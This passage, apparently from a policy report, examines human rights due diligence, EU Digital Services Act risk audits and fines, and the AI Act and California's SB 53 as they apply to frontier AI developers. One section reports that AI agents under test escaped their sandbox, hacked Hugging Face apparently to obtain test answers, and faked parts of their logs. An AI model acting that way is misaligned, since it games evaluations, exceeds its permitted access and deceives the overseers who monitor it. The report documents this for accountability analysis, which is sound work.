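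GNI membership did not prevent the harm in Myanmar or the surveillance of Palestinians. Neither began with the kind of government demand GNI was set up to handle. Myanmar's army posted on Facebook like any other user, and the Israeli army paid for the technology it used.

### What companies disclose

Published assessments are rare. In *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, reports that 77 of 200 large companies in the digital sector (38%) had published principles for ethical AI. Only 24 explained how they oversaw AI internally. None showed that it had done comprehensive human rights impact assessments of the AI systems it developed, bought or used, and none disclosed the results.

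The alliance's count of zero partly reflects a strict definition. Google published a summary of its celebrity study, and Microsoft published a summary of its 2025 assessment of generative AI, but the alliance wanted to know which systems a company had examined, which groups of people those systems affected and what the company had found. Only a study commissioned by Microsoft, on technology licensed to law enforcement agencies, came close to providing this. Outsiders need such details to compare a company's findings with its later conduct. They can make that comparison in the Myanmar case because Facebook published the full study.

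Fewer companies are taking even the simpler step of publishing principles for the first time. Nine did so in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. The companies that were easiest to persuade may have published already, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the others are becoming more hostile.

Companies are also answering a smaller share of questions about alleged abuses. Between 2013 and 2023 the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, sent over 300 technology companies more than 700 requests to respond to public allegations. The centre's *Accusations and actions* gives an overall response rate of 48%, lower than in clothing or mining. The rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023, though part of the fall may be because the centre was contacting more companies by then. In conflict zones, where the Guiding Principles call for extra care, companies answered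 43% of requests. Apple and Telegram never answered.

| Type of company | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| Members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate responsibility scheme | 65% |
| Companies with a human rights policy | 62% |
| GNI members | 60% |
| Members of neither the Global Compact nor GNI | 37% |

A human rights policy is therefore some indication of whether a company will reply, perhaps because companies with a policy employ someone to answer letters. Companies that already cared about their reputation were probably also more likely to adopt a policy or join a scheme. Response rates don't show whether a company provided a remedy, since one that answers every letter with a denial can count as fully responsive.

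### Lost human rights jobs

Some companies have been cutting the staff who carry out the assessments and answer the letters. In April 2026 the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre surveyed people who had left or lost a human rights job since November 2024. *Retreat or respect?* reports that 85 people replied, of whom 32 had worked inside companies and 26 at consultancies. Most of those who left companies did so because the company abolished their position. Eight of the 11 who had worked for American companies said their employer had cut its human rights staff by more than a fifth. Former consultants described a lack of clients, so companies seem to be commissioning less outside work as well.

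A survey of people who left cannot show how common the cuts are, and it covered all industries, not only technology. The centre also asked 54 leading American companies directly, but only 13 answered. Five of those had reduced their human rights staff, four had kept the same number and four had hired more. Three had cut their budgets, one by 40%. The companies that did not answer may have cut more. But the centre found no reports of companies leaving GNI, and most published policies, which cost less to keep than staff, remain in place.

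Several respondents said the work had become narrower. One person laid off by a technology company summed up the new approach as "More compliance, less 'go beyond'". Legal departments were taking over some of the work, and a former oil company employee said lawyers were limiting what the company disclosed.

Changes in politics and regulation outside the United States, especially to the EU due diligence directive, were among the most common explanations for the cuts, given by 40 of the 85 individuals and six of the 13 companies. Respondents also cited cost-cutting, American politics and new priorities among managers. Companies in Germany had likewise cut posts because they expected weaker rules. Some of the voluntary work evidently depended on the prospect of a law, and it began to shrink when the EU weakened that law, three years before any company had to comply.

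## What have compulsory risk assessments and audits of online platforms achieved?

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the harm they may do. This is a legal duty, whereas a technology company can abolish a voluntary human rights team. The Act's strictest rules, including this one, apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include social networks, marketplaces, app stores and pornography sites.

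The Act avoids two gaps in the EU due diligence directive. Platforms must look for risks from how people use their services, as well as from the services' design, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). They must also assess those risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

### The yearly cycle

The owner of a video app that many teenagers use, for example, must identify the app's "systemic risks" each year. The term covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and users' well-being. The owner must consider how the app's algorithms, moderation and advertising affect these risks, then take proportionate and effective measures, such as recommending fewer videos about extreme dieting.

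The company also hires and pays an outside auditor. For each obligation, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company must respond in a further report. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) sets out this sequence article by article. The company sends these documents to the European Commission and publishes a version of them. The Commission can order changes and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the current maximum under the due diligence directive.

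### How platforms measured their risks

The first 19 services published their reports in November 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, the assessments contained little that was not already in the companies' content policies and terms of service. Later rounds have also drawn criticism. *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), a review by the European civil society group ECNL covering Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, criticises vague descriptions of risk and claims without supporting information. It asks platforms to examine harm to fundamental rights as carefully as other risks.

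The Act prescribes no method for measuring a risk, so a company can easily pick one that understates its risks. Ernicke's *Digital Services Act*, written for the German site ComputerBase, reports that the Chinese marketplace AliExpress underestimated how many illegal products it carried because it relied on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. AliExpress had also failed to assess realistically whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026).

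Platforms often report how much they do rather than whether it works. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but it was unclear how many more it had missed, as Scott and Jahangir note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). In audit reports published in 2025, auditors still found that companies had not linked the steps they took to anything measurable.

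A platform may also describe a risk but leave out its own part in it. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, made of people without their consent. In its 2026 assessment, X accepts that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that the assessment mostly discusses images made elsewhere.

Official guidance seems to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and by 2026 most companies were comparing their own measures with them. Snapchat, for instance, added to its assessment the risk that criminals recruit children through its app. But Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but could not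 make it change.

### What the auditors concluded

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

As with the repair figures in Bangladesh, the results look harsh or mild depending on the measure. Auditors gave an adverse or qualified overall opinion on 18 of the 19 services in the first year, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Yet companies complied with more than 85% of the requirements on average. The two figures are compatible because one failed obligation is enough to rule out a positive overall opinion.

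KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows the same pattern a year later. Nineteen of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, but only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11%. KPMG regards the fall as an improvement, but it audits some of these platforms itself, and its percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion.

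In the second year, auditors gave a fully positive opinion to 87% of services for keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, but to only 32% for identifying and analysing the risks and 30% for taking effective measures. Negative opinions on the last two duties were rare, at 5% and 9%. Most of the other opinions were positive with comments, and for nearly a fifth of services the auditor could not reach a conclusion.

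Albert, who read all 19 first-round reports, found that auditors mainly checked whether a company had written down a process and linked each risk to a measure. Three of them recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs an assessment before launch, but none said that a particular feature should have had one.

Such caution partly reflects the auditors' methods. The first audits followed a standard with roots in financial auditing, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). An auditor inspects documents, interviews managers and tests whether a procedure works on a given day. This suits an accounting system, which changes slowly, better than an algorithm that responds differently to each user. The auditor must also rely on what the platform says about itself, which may be wrong. In earlier research that the paper cites, TikTok gave "You commented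 on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create accounts that imitate a type of user, such as a 15-year-old, and record which advertisements the platform shows those accounts. This would resemble the engineers' repeat readings in Gujarat but be less conclusive, because small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result.

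Other researchers found similar weaknesses in the audits of simpler duties. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined 19 audit reports and found that auditors had serious difficulty verifying what platforms publish about their own moderation. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms were audited on their duty to let influencers disclose paid promotion. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently.

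### X changes its auditor

FTI also audited X in the first round and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on compliance with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. At one point X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but never produced it.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same issues and might disagree with FTI. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on obligations under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group gave this guidance because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts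 them.

When X switched from FTI to BDO, it could predict that BDO would stay silent on the issues where FTI had been most critical, much as a factory can pick a lenient social auditor. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, though, and some EU audit rules require it.

The industry's guidance also means that auditors say the least about the platforms that most worry the Commission. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Commission later imposed its largest fine on AliExpress for failing in those duties.

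### Investigations and fines

By January 2026 the European Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, by KPMG's count. The table shows the most important cases for risk assessment and product design, along with the first fine. The dates come mainly from the Commission's list, updated in late July 2026.

| Service | Opened | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Launching a rewards programme without assessing its risks | Binding promise to withdraw it, August 2024 |
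| X | December 2023 | Transparency | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Temu | October 2024 | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | May 2024 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
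| Facebook and Instagram | April 2024 | Assessing and reducing the risk of scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |

Two of the three fines therefore concerned risk assessment itself. The Commission announced the larger one, against AliExpress, in *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), and also ordered the company to fix the problem. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit a plan. Corder reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026) that the company called the fine disproportionate. AliExpress told DW that it would appeal.

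The TikTok Lite case is better evidence of constraint than either fine. The app gave users points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for rewards. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case to enforce TikTok's duty to assess the feature before launch, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. In response, TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

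TikTok could drop the rewards without changing its main app. The addictive design cases concern features that are central to the business, and the companies are resisting. The Commission suggested that TikTok change features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a fine of 6% of that amount could reach about $11 billion. The EU has continued to press TikTok to change its feed (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). The features at issue on Instagram and Facebook include infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*).

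Meta has settled a different dispute by making binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, as the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

The Commission is slow when a company does not give in. It issued the three fines between 19 and 28 months after opening the cases, and took 31 months to reach a preliminary finding in the scam case. A fine also does not compensate someone who bought a dangerous toy. According to Peers, the EU courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the Act.

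### Did the reports give regulators anything new?

Critics object that a platform decides which risks to describe and how to measure them, then pays an auditor to check its work against standards it largely set itself. Supporters reply that outsiders previously had to rely on leaks and whatever companies chose to reveal. *Making sense of the Digital Services Act*, from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, a German research institute, argues that the Act's most important achievement can be insight into what platforms do.

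The Commission and national authorities searched the first set of reports for recurring risks, as Scott describes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025). In their own report, they identified almost all of the platforms' main failings but still judged the platforms' measures generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. They relied partly on what the platforms had said about themselves, which may explain the mild conclusion.

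The scam case against Meta supports the reply more strongly. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission points out that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission treats this as evidence that Meta failed to learn from experience. Compulsory annual assessments, even bland ones, create a record that a regulator can later use against the company.

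But the record was useful because the Commission could also demand internal information and had received complaints from Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The Commission did not mention the audits in its announcement. The assessments have therefore helped an investigator with legal powers, but there is little sign so far that the audits have helped.

Researchers can also request data that platforms do not publish. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites, so its findings will not depend on Google's choice of metric.

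### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules, as Stanciuc reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Peers's October update of the list of designated services included no other AI assistant as a service in its own right, though the Act covers Grok because it is part of X.

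OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a database of the advertisements it shows. Its assessment must cover harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, which would include a chatbot encouraging a teenager's thoughts of suicide. Google has already added unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI for thinking about suicide to its 2026 assessment.

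But the teenager may never use the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), say it is unsettled whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. They argue that the duties could, because a search engine's provider must also assess its "related systems", and the chat function may be one. The design of the underlying model, including its training data and how it ranks sources, also affects the answers search users receive. If OpenAI accepted only the narrowest reading, its assessment could leave out most of what people do with ChatGPT.

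Even on the broad reading, the designation applies to ChatGPT, so it would not cover a recruitment firm's own tool built on the same model. These rules also do not apply to a developer whose assistant has fewer than 45 million users in the EU, however capable its model is. The AI Act's duties for model developers are separate.

The first services published their risk assessments and audits 19 months after the Commission designated them. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first reports would appear around the end of March 2028.

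## What do frontier AI developers already do, and what does the law already require of them?

The Digital Services Act applies to OpenAI through ChatGPT's search function, but may not cover much of what people do with the underlying models. Developers have mostly written their own rules for these models. Google, Meta and Microsoft have human rights policies that predate the AI boom. The newer companies rely on safety frameworks, which are published rules on the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The European Union and California have since turned parts of these frameworks into law.

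### Policies, assessments and complaints

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A to F. A panel of seven outside experts sets the grades for the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The table shows some of these grades beside each company's public record on human rights.

| Company | Public human rights policy | Published human rights assessments | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
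|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Summary on celebrity recognition | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Myanmar in full, others in summary | C- | D- |
| Microsoft | Yes | Summary on generative AI, among others | Not graded | Not graded |
| OpenAI | None evident | None evident | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | None evident | None evident | B- | B- |
| xAI | None evident | None evident | D | F |

"None evident" means the company has no well-known public document of this kind, though it may still do some of the work internally. The companies with the best grades for safety frameworks are not the ones with human rights policies, so having one kind of document is poor evidence that a company has the other.

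The grades mostly reflect what companies publish or tell the institute. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Within weeks, agents in one of its tests had broken into another company's systems. The index also has no indicator specifically for data workers' pay, greenhouse gas emissions or compensation.

A person who has never used a company's products has few ways to complain to it. EU data protection law lets anyone ask a developer to correct or erase their personal data, and California requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them. Both are much weaker than the grievance mechanism that the Guiding Principles describe. A job applicant rejected by a biased model could write to the developer, but no one independent would have to decide the complaint. Meta offers more than other developers by funding an Oversight Board that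 reviews decisions about posts on its social networks, but the board does not award compensation.

### Selling to the military

On 5 May 2026 Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military uses of generative AI. OpenAI replied a week later. Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published OpenAI's response in *Global*. A reply is weak evidence that a company carries out due diligence, as the response rates of older technology companies showed. A company that does not reply may still have a due diligence process.

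According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

Refusing a customer's terms despite such losses is one of the four signs of constraint, and Anthropic gave up more than Facebook, Google or Microsoft did in the earlier cases. But the refusal followed from Anthropic's own rules on use, and there is no evidence that a human rights process led to it. Anthropic's tracking was weaker. A developer cannot check whether its limits work if it does not know what its customer did. When interviewers asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly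 killed around 120 children, he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

### Safety frameworks beside due diligence

Under a typical safety framework, the developer chooses a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests each new model before release and, if the model reaches a threshold, adds safeguards, limits who can use the model or holds it back. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

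| | Human rights due diligence | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harms it looks for | Any harm to people's rights, including those of suppliers' workers | A few catastrophes, mainly from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| People consulted | Those affected, or people who can speak for them | Technical specialists and outside testers |
| What triggers action | Actual or possible harm, with the most severe first | A test result that crosses a threshold |
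| What the company publishes | Enough for outsiders to judge its response | The framework, and a summary of results with each model |
| Who gets compensation | People harmed, if the company caused or contributed to the harm | Nobody |

The safety framework is better than due diligence in two ways. It requires a test before release, whereas most of the human rights assessments described so far came after the harm. It also sets a test result that should stop or restrict a release, while due diligence leaves the company to weigh each case. These thresholds have had some effect. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws in operating systems and browsers, and the Future of Life Institute counts it among the systems whose developers judged them too consequential to release without strict limits.

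The same index reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded successor, within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. The order used export control powers and had nothing to do with human rights or Anthropic's framework, but it shows that a government can stop a release quickly if it has the power and wants to use it.

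Frameworks are weakest on how developers decide whether to release a model or pause. The index criticises OpenAI for letting its leadership override its safety advisory group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that senior executives wanted. xAI has thresholds but no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

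The developers' argument for that condition is that if one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the dangerous model arrives anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer. Under the Guiding Principles, however, a clothing brand remains responsible for harm it contributes to, even if another brand would have bought the same shirts. By the same reasoning, a developer could not justify a severe harm by pointing to a competitor, though it would still be free to release a model with safeguards.

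A bigger difference is the range of harms covered. Due diligence requires a company to act even on a locked fire exit at one factory. Harms that kill or injure people one at a time, such as suicides encouraged by a chatbot, do not fit a framework built around single catastrophes. Bereaved families have gone to court instead, and the Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google.

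### The OECD and United Nations on AI

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, would widen the range of harms that developers look for. It applies the six steps of due diligence to three groups of companies, which OECD Watch summarises as follows:

- suppliers of finance, hardware, data, code and other inputs;
- companies that design, develop and deploy AI;
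- companies and institutions that use it, such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers.

A frontier developer belongs to the second group, but due diligence also covers its business partners in the other two. It would therefore have to consider the people who label its data and the job applicants whom a customer's recruitment tool rejects. Under the guidance, companies should also consult affected people at every step, which safety frameworks rarely provide for.

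OECD Watch, whose members spent two years pressing for stronger guidance, was disappointed by the final text. It objects that the guidance does not list AI's many harms to people and the environment or illustrate them with examples. It also wanted a clear warning about the use of AI by governments, especially repressive ones, and a plain statement that other AI laws and standards neglect consultation and remedy.

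The missing list matters because the company makes the first selection of risks. A developer that already tests for biological weapons could call them its most severe risk, which may be right, and never consider the risks to data workers. A list would not force it to act, but would make the omission easier to point out. The lack of a warning about governments is also a serious gap, because many developers now seek military contracts. OECD Watch still advises campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints, which could go to the National Contact Points.

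United Nations bodies have been moving in the same direction. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported on how businesses and states, such as a hospital or police force choosing a system, buy and use AI. The report does not set out what the developer of the underlying model should do. In 2026 the UN human rights office called for binding duties, but that call has no legal force by itself, so any duty on developers still has to come from legislators.

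### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53). Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the largest models passed years ago.

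The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering (Article 55). These duties resemble the due diligence steps of identifying risks, acting on them and reporting. Systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights, so in principle the Act covers more than catastrophes.

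The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Following it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't has to show compliance in some other way. The code's safety chapter requires a written framework, a report on each model before it goes on the EU market, and in many cases outside testing. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

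- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion in judging what they find. A developer could decide that bias in recruitment is a problem for its customers to handle and not a systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

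The Commission enforces these rules and can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market (Articles 91 to 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU due diligence directive has the same maximum percentage, but the AI Act's duties already apply.

In principle, these powers could produce two of the four signs of constraint, a delayed release and a changed model, but not compensation. A company that builds on a model can lodge a complaint against the model's developer (Article 89), but the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages.

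The duties on model developers began in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took at least 19 months from opening a case to imposing a fine. On that timetable, even a case opened on the first possible day would not lead to a fine before March 2028.

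The prospect of enforcement may already have influenced what companies write. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as EU and US deadlines approached. But its reviewers found that some of the new versions still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A fuller framework with those gaps would be closer to symbolic compliance than to constraint.

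### California's law on frontier developers

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure. Its strictest duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires these large developers to:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
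- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury;
- let staff who work on these risks report serious dangers without retaliation.

The law took effect in January 2026 and made developers' own promises enforceable, unlike voluntary due diligence commitments such as NSO Group's human rights policy. But developers still write those promises, and they can weaken their frameworks at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that no longer wants to pause at a red line can therefore lawfully delete its pledge to do so. Vague wording also protects developers, because a prosecutor cannot easily prove that a company broke a rule with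 no clear threshold.

The law covers a narrow set of risks. A developer's framework has to address catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves out most of what Amnesty asked about. The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, so they don't cover a contractor who labels disturbing text in Nairobi.

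Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, none of which goes to the people harmed. OpenAI, with revenue of about $40 billion a year, takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes.

The first public allegation that a developer had breached SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. SB 53 makes such a dispute a legal question as well as a reputational one, although only the attorney general can bring it to court.

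### The Hugging Face attack

A much more serious test of the law came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting it to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

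OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly by its results. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody had been hurt.

The law makes one kind of incident reportable even if no one is injured. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A prosecutor could therefore argue that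 the incident was reportable, but would still have to prove that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even a report would have been confidential, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The public will get only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Under the Guiding Principles, a company whose work carries a risk of severe harm should disclose more than this. OpenAI published its own account in August and said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Publicity and the attack itself explain these changes in conduct better than SB 53 does.

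On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are much older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were secure and closely monitored, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

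A public assurance can become a legal liability. In this case, a prosecutor is using OpenAI's statements about safe testing to claim that it misled people. Other developers could respond by promising less. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would be small unless a court counted a great many violations. A court order to stop the alleged practices would matter more, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

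None of the allegations has been through a trial. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, SB 53's reporting duties had given the state very little information of its own.

The rules are already changing. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Like the Bangladesh Accord, these changes came only after a disaster, though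 a far smaller one.

### Kenyan data workers

None of these laws deals with the people who help make the models. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text for a filter that would keep ChatGPT from producing abusive content. Sama's staff in Kenya read descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for hours a day. TIME calculated that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama said they could earn up to $3.74.

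The four workers TIME interviewed said that the material had scarred them mentally and that the counselling was inadequate. Sama disputed this and said therapists were available. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. In July 2023, former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

OpenAI gave the same reply that clothing brands used to give about their suppliers, and it is not a complete answer under the Guiding Principles. Whether OpenAI should also help compensate the workers depends on whether it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it.

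The answer may differ for pay and for trauma. OpenAI paid Sama a contract rate of $12.50 an hour, at least six times what TIME says the workers took home. Sama said the fee also had to cover costs such as buildings and managers. Still, OpenAI does not seem to have forced down its supplier's price as the buyers of Bangladeshi trousers did. On pay, its main failure was not making sure that enough of the money reached the workers, which looks more like direct linkage.

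The trauma came from the task itself. OpenAI needed people to read this material and could foresee what that might do to them. It could have required and paid for shorter shifts, limits on exposure to the worst texts, and independent counselling. These facts are a good argument that OpenAI contributed to the harm and should help provide a remedy.

Safety frameworks miss this problem altogether. The labelled text made the model safer and helped protect millions of users from abusive content, but the work harmed a few dozen people whom no capability test would identify. Human rights due diligence is designed to find that sort of harm, and the EU directive would probably cover it from 2029.

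For now, the workers' best route may be a local court. More than 180 Facebook content moderators in Kenya sued Meta and Sama in 2023 over their dismissal and working conditions, and doctors later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 moderators. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and let the case go ahead. The moderators checked social media posts and did not train OpenAI's models, but the ruling could help data workers in a similar position. It also gives them a court willing to hear a claim against the foreign company, which the North Mara residents lacked in Ontario.

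### A complaint about OpenAI's emissions

In early December 2026 the legal group ClientEarth and the Dutch group Leitmotiv filed a complaint with the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, the independent experts who examine human rights problems for the council, about OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions. The groups argue that climate change threatens human rights, including the rights to life, food, water and health, and that OpenAI has published neither its emissions nor a plan to cut them. They want the experts to clarify what the company must do and disclose.

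Without figures from OpenAI, the complainants made their own estimate. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's activities could add 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030. Some reports give 127 million tons, which is about the same amount in American short tons. The estimate covers electricity for data centres, their construction, and components such as chips. Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026) notes that one of Leitmotiv's founders thinks the estimate may be too low, because it leaves out the private gas plants that some data centres are building.

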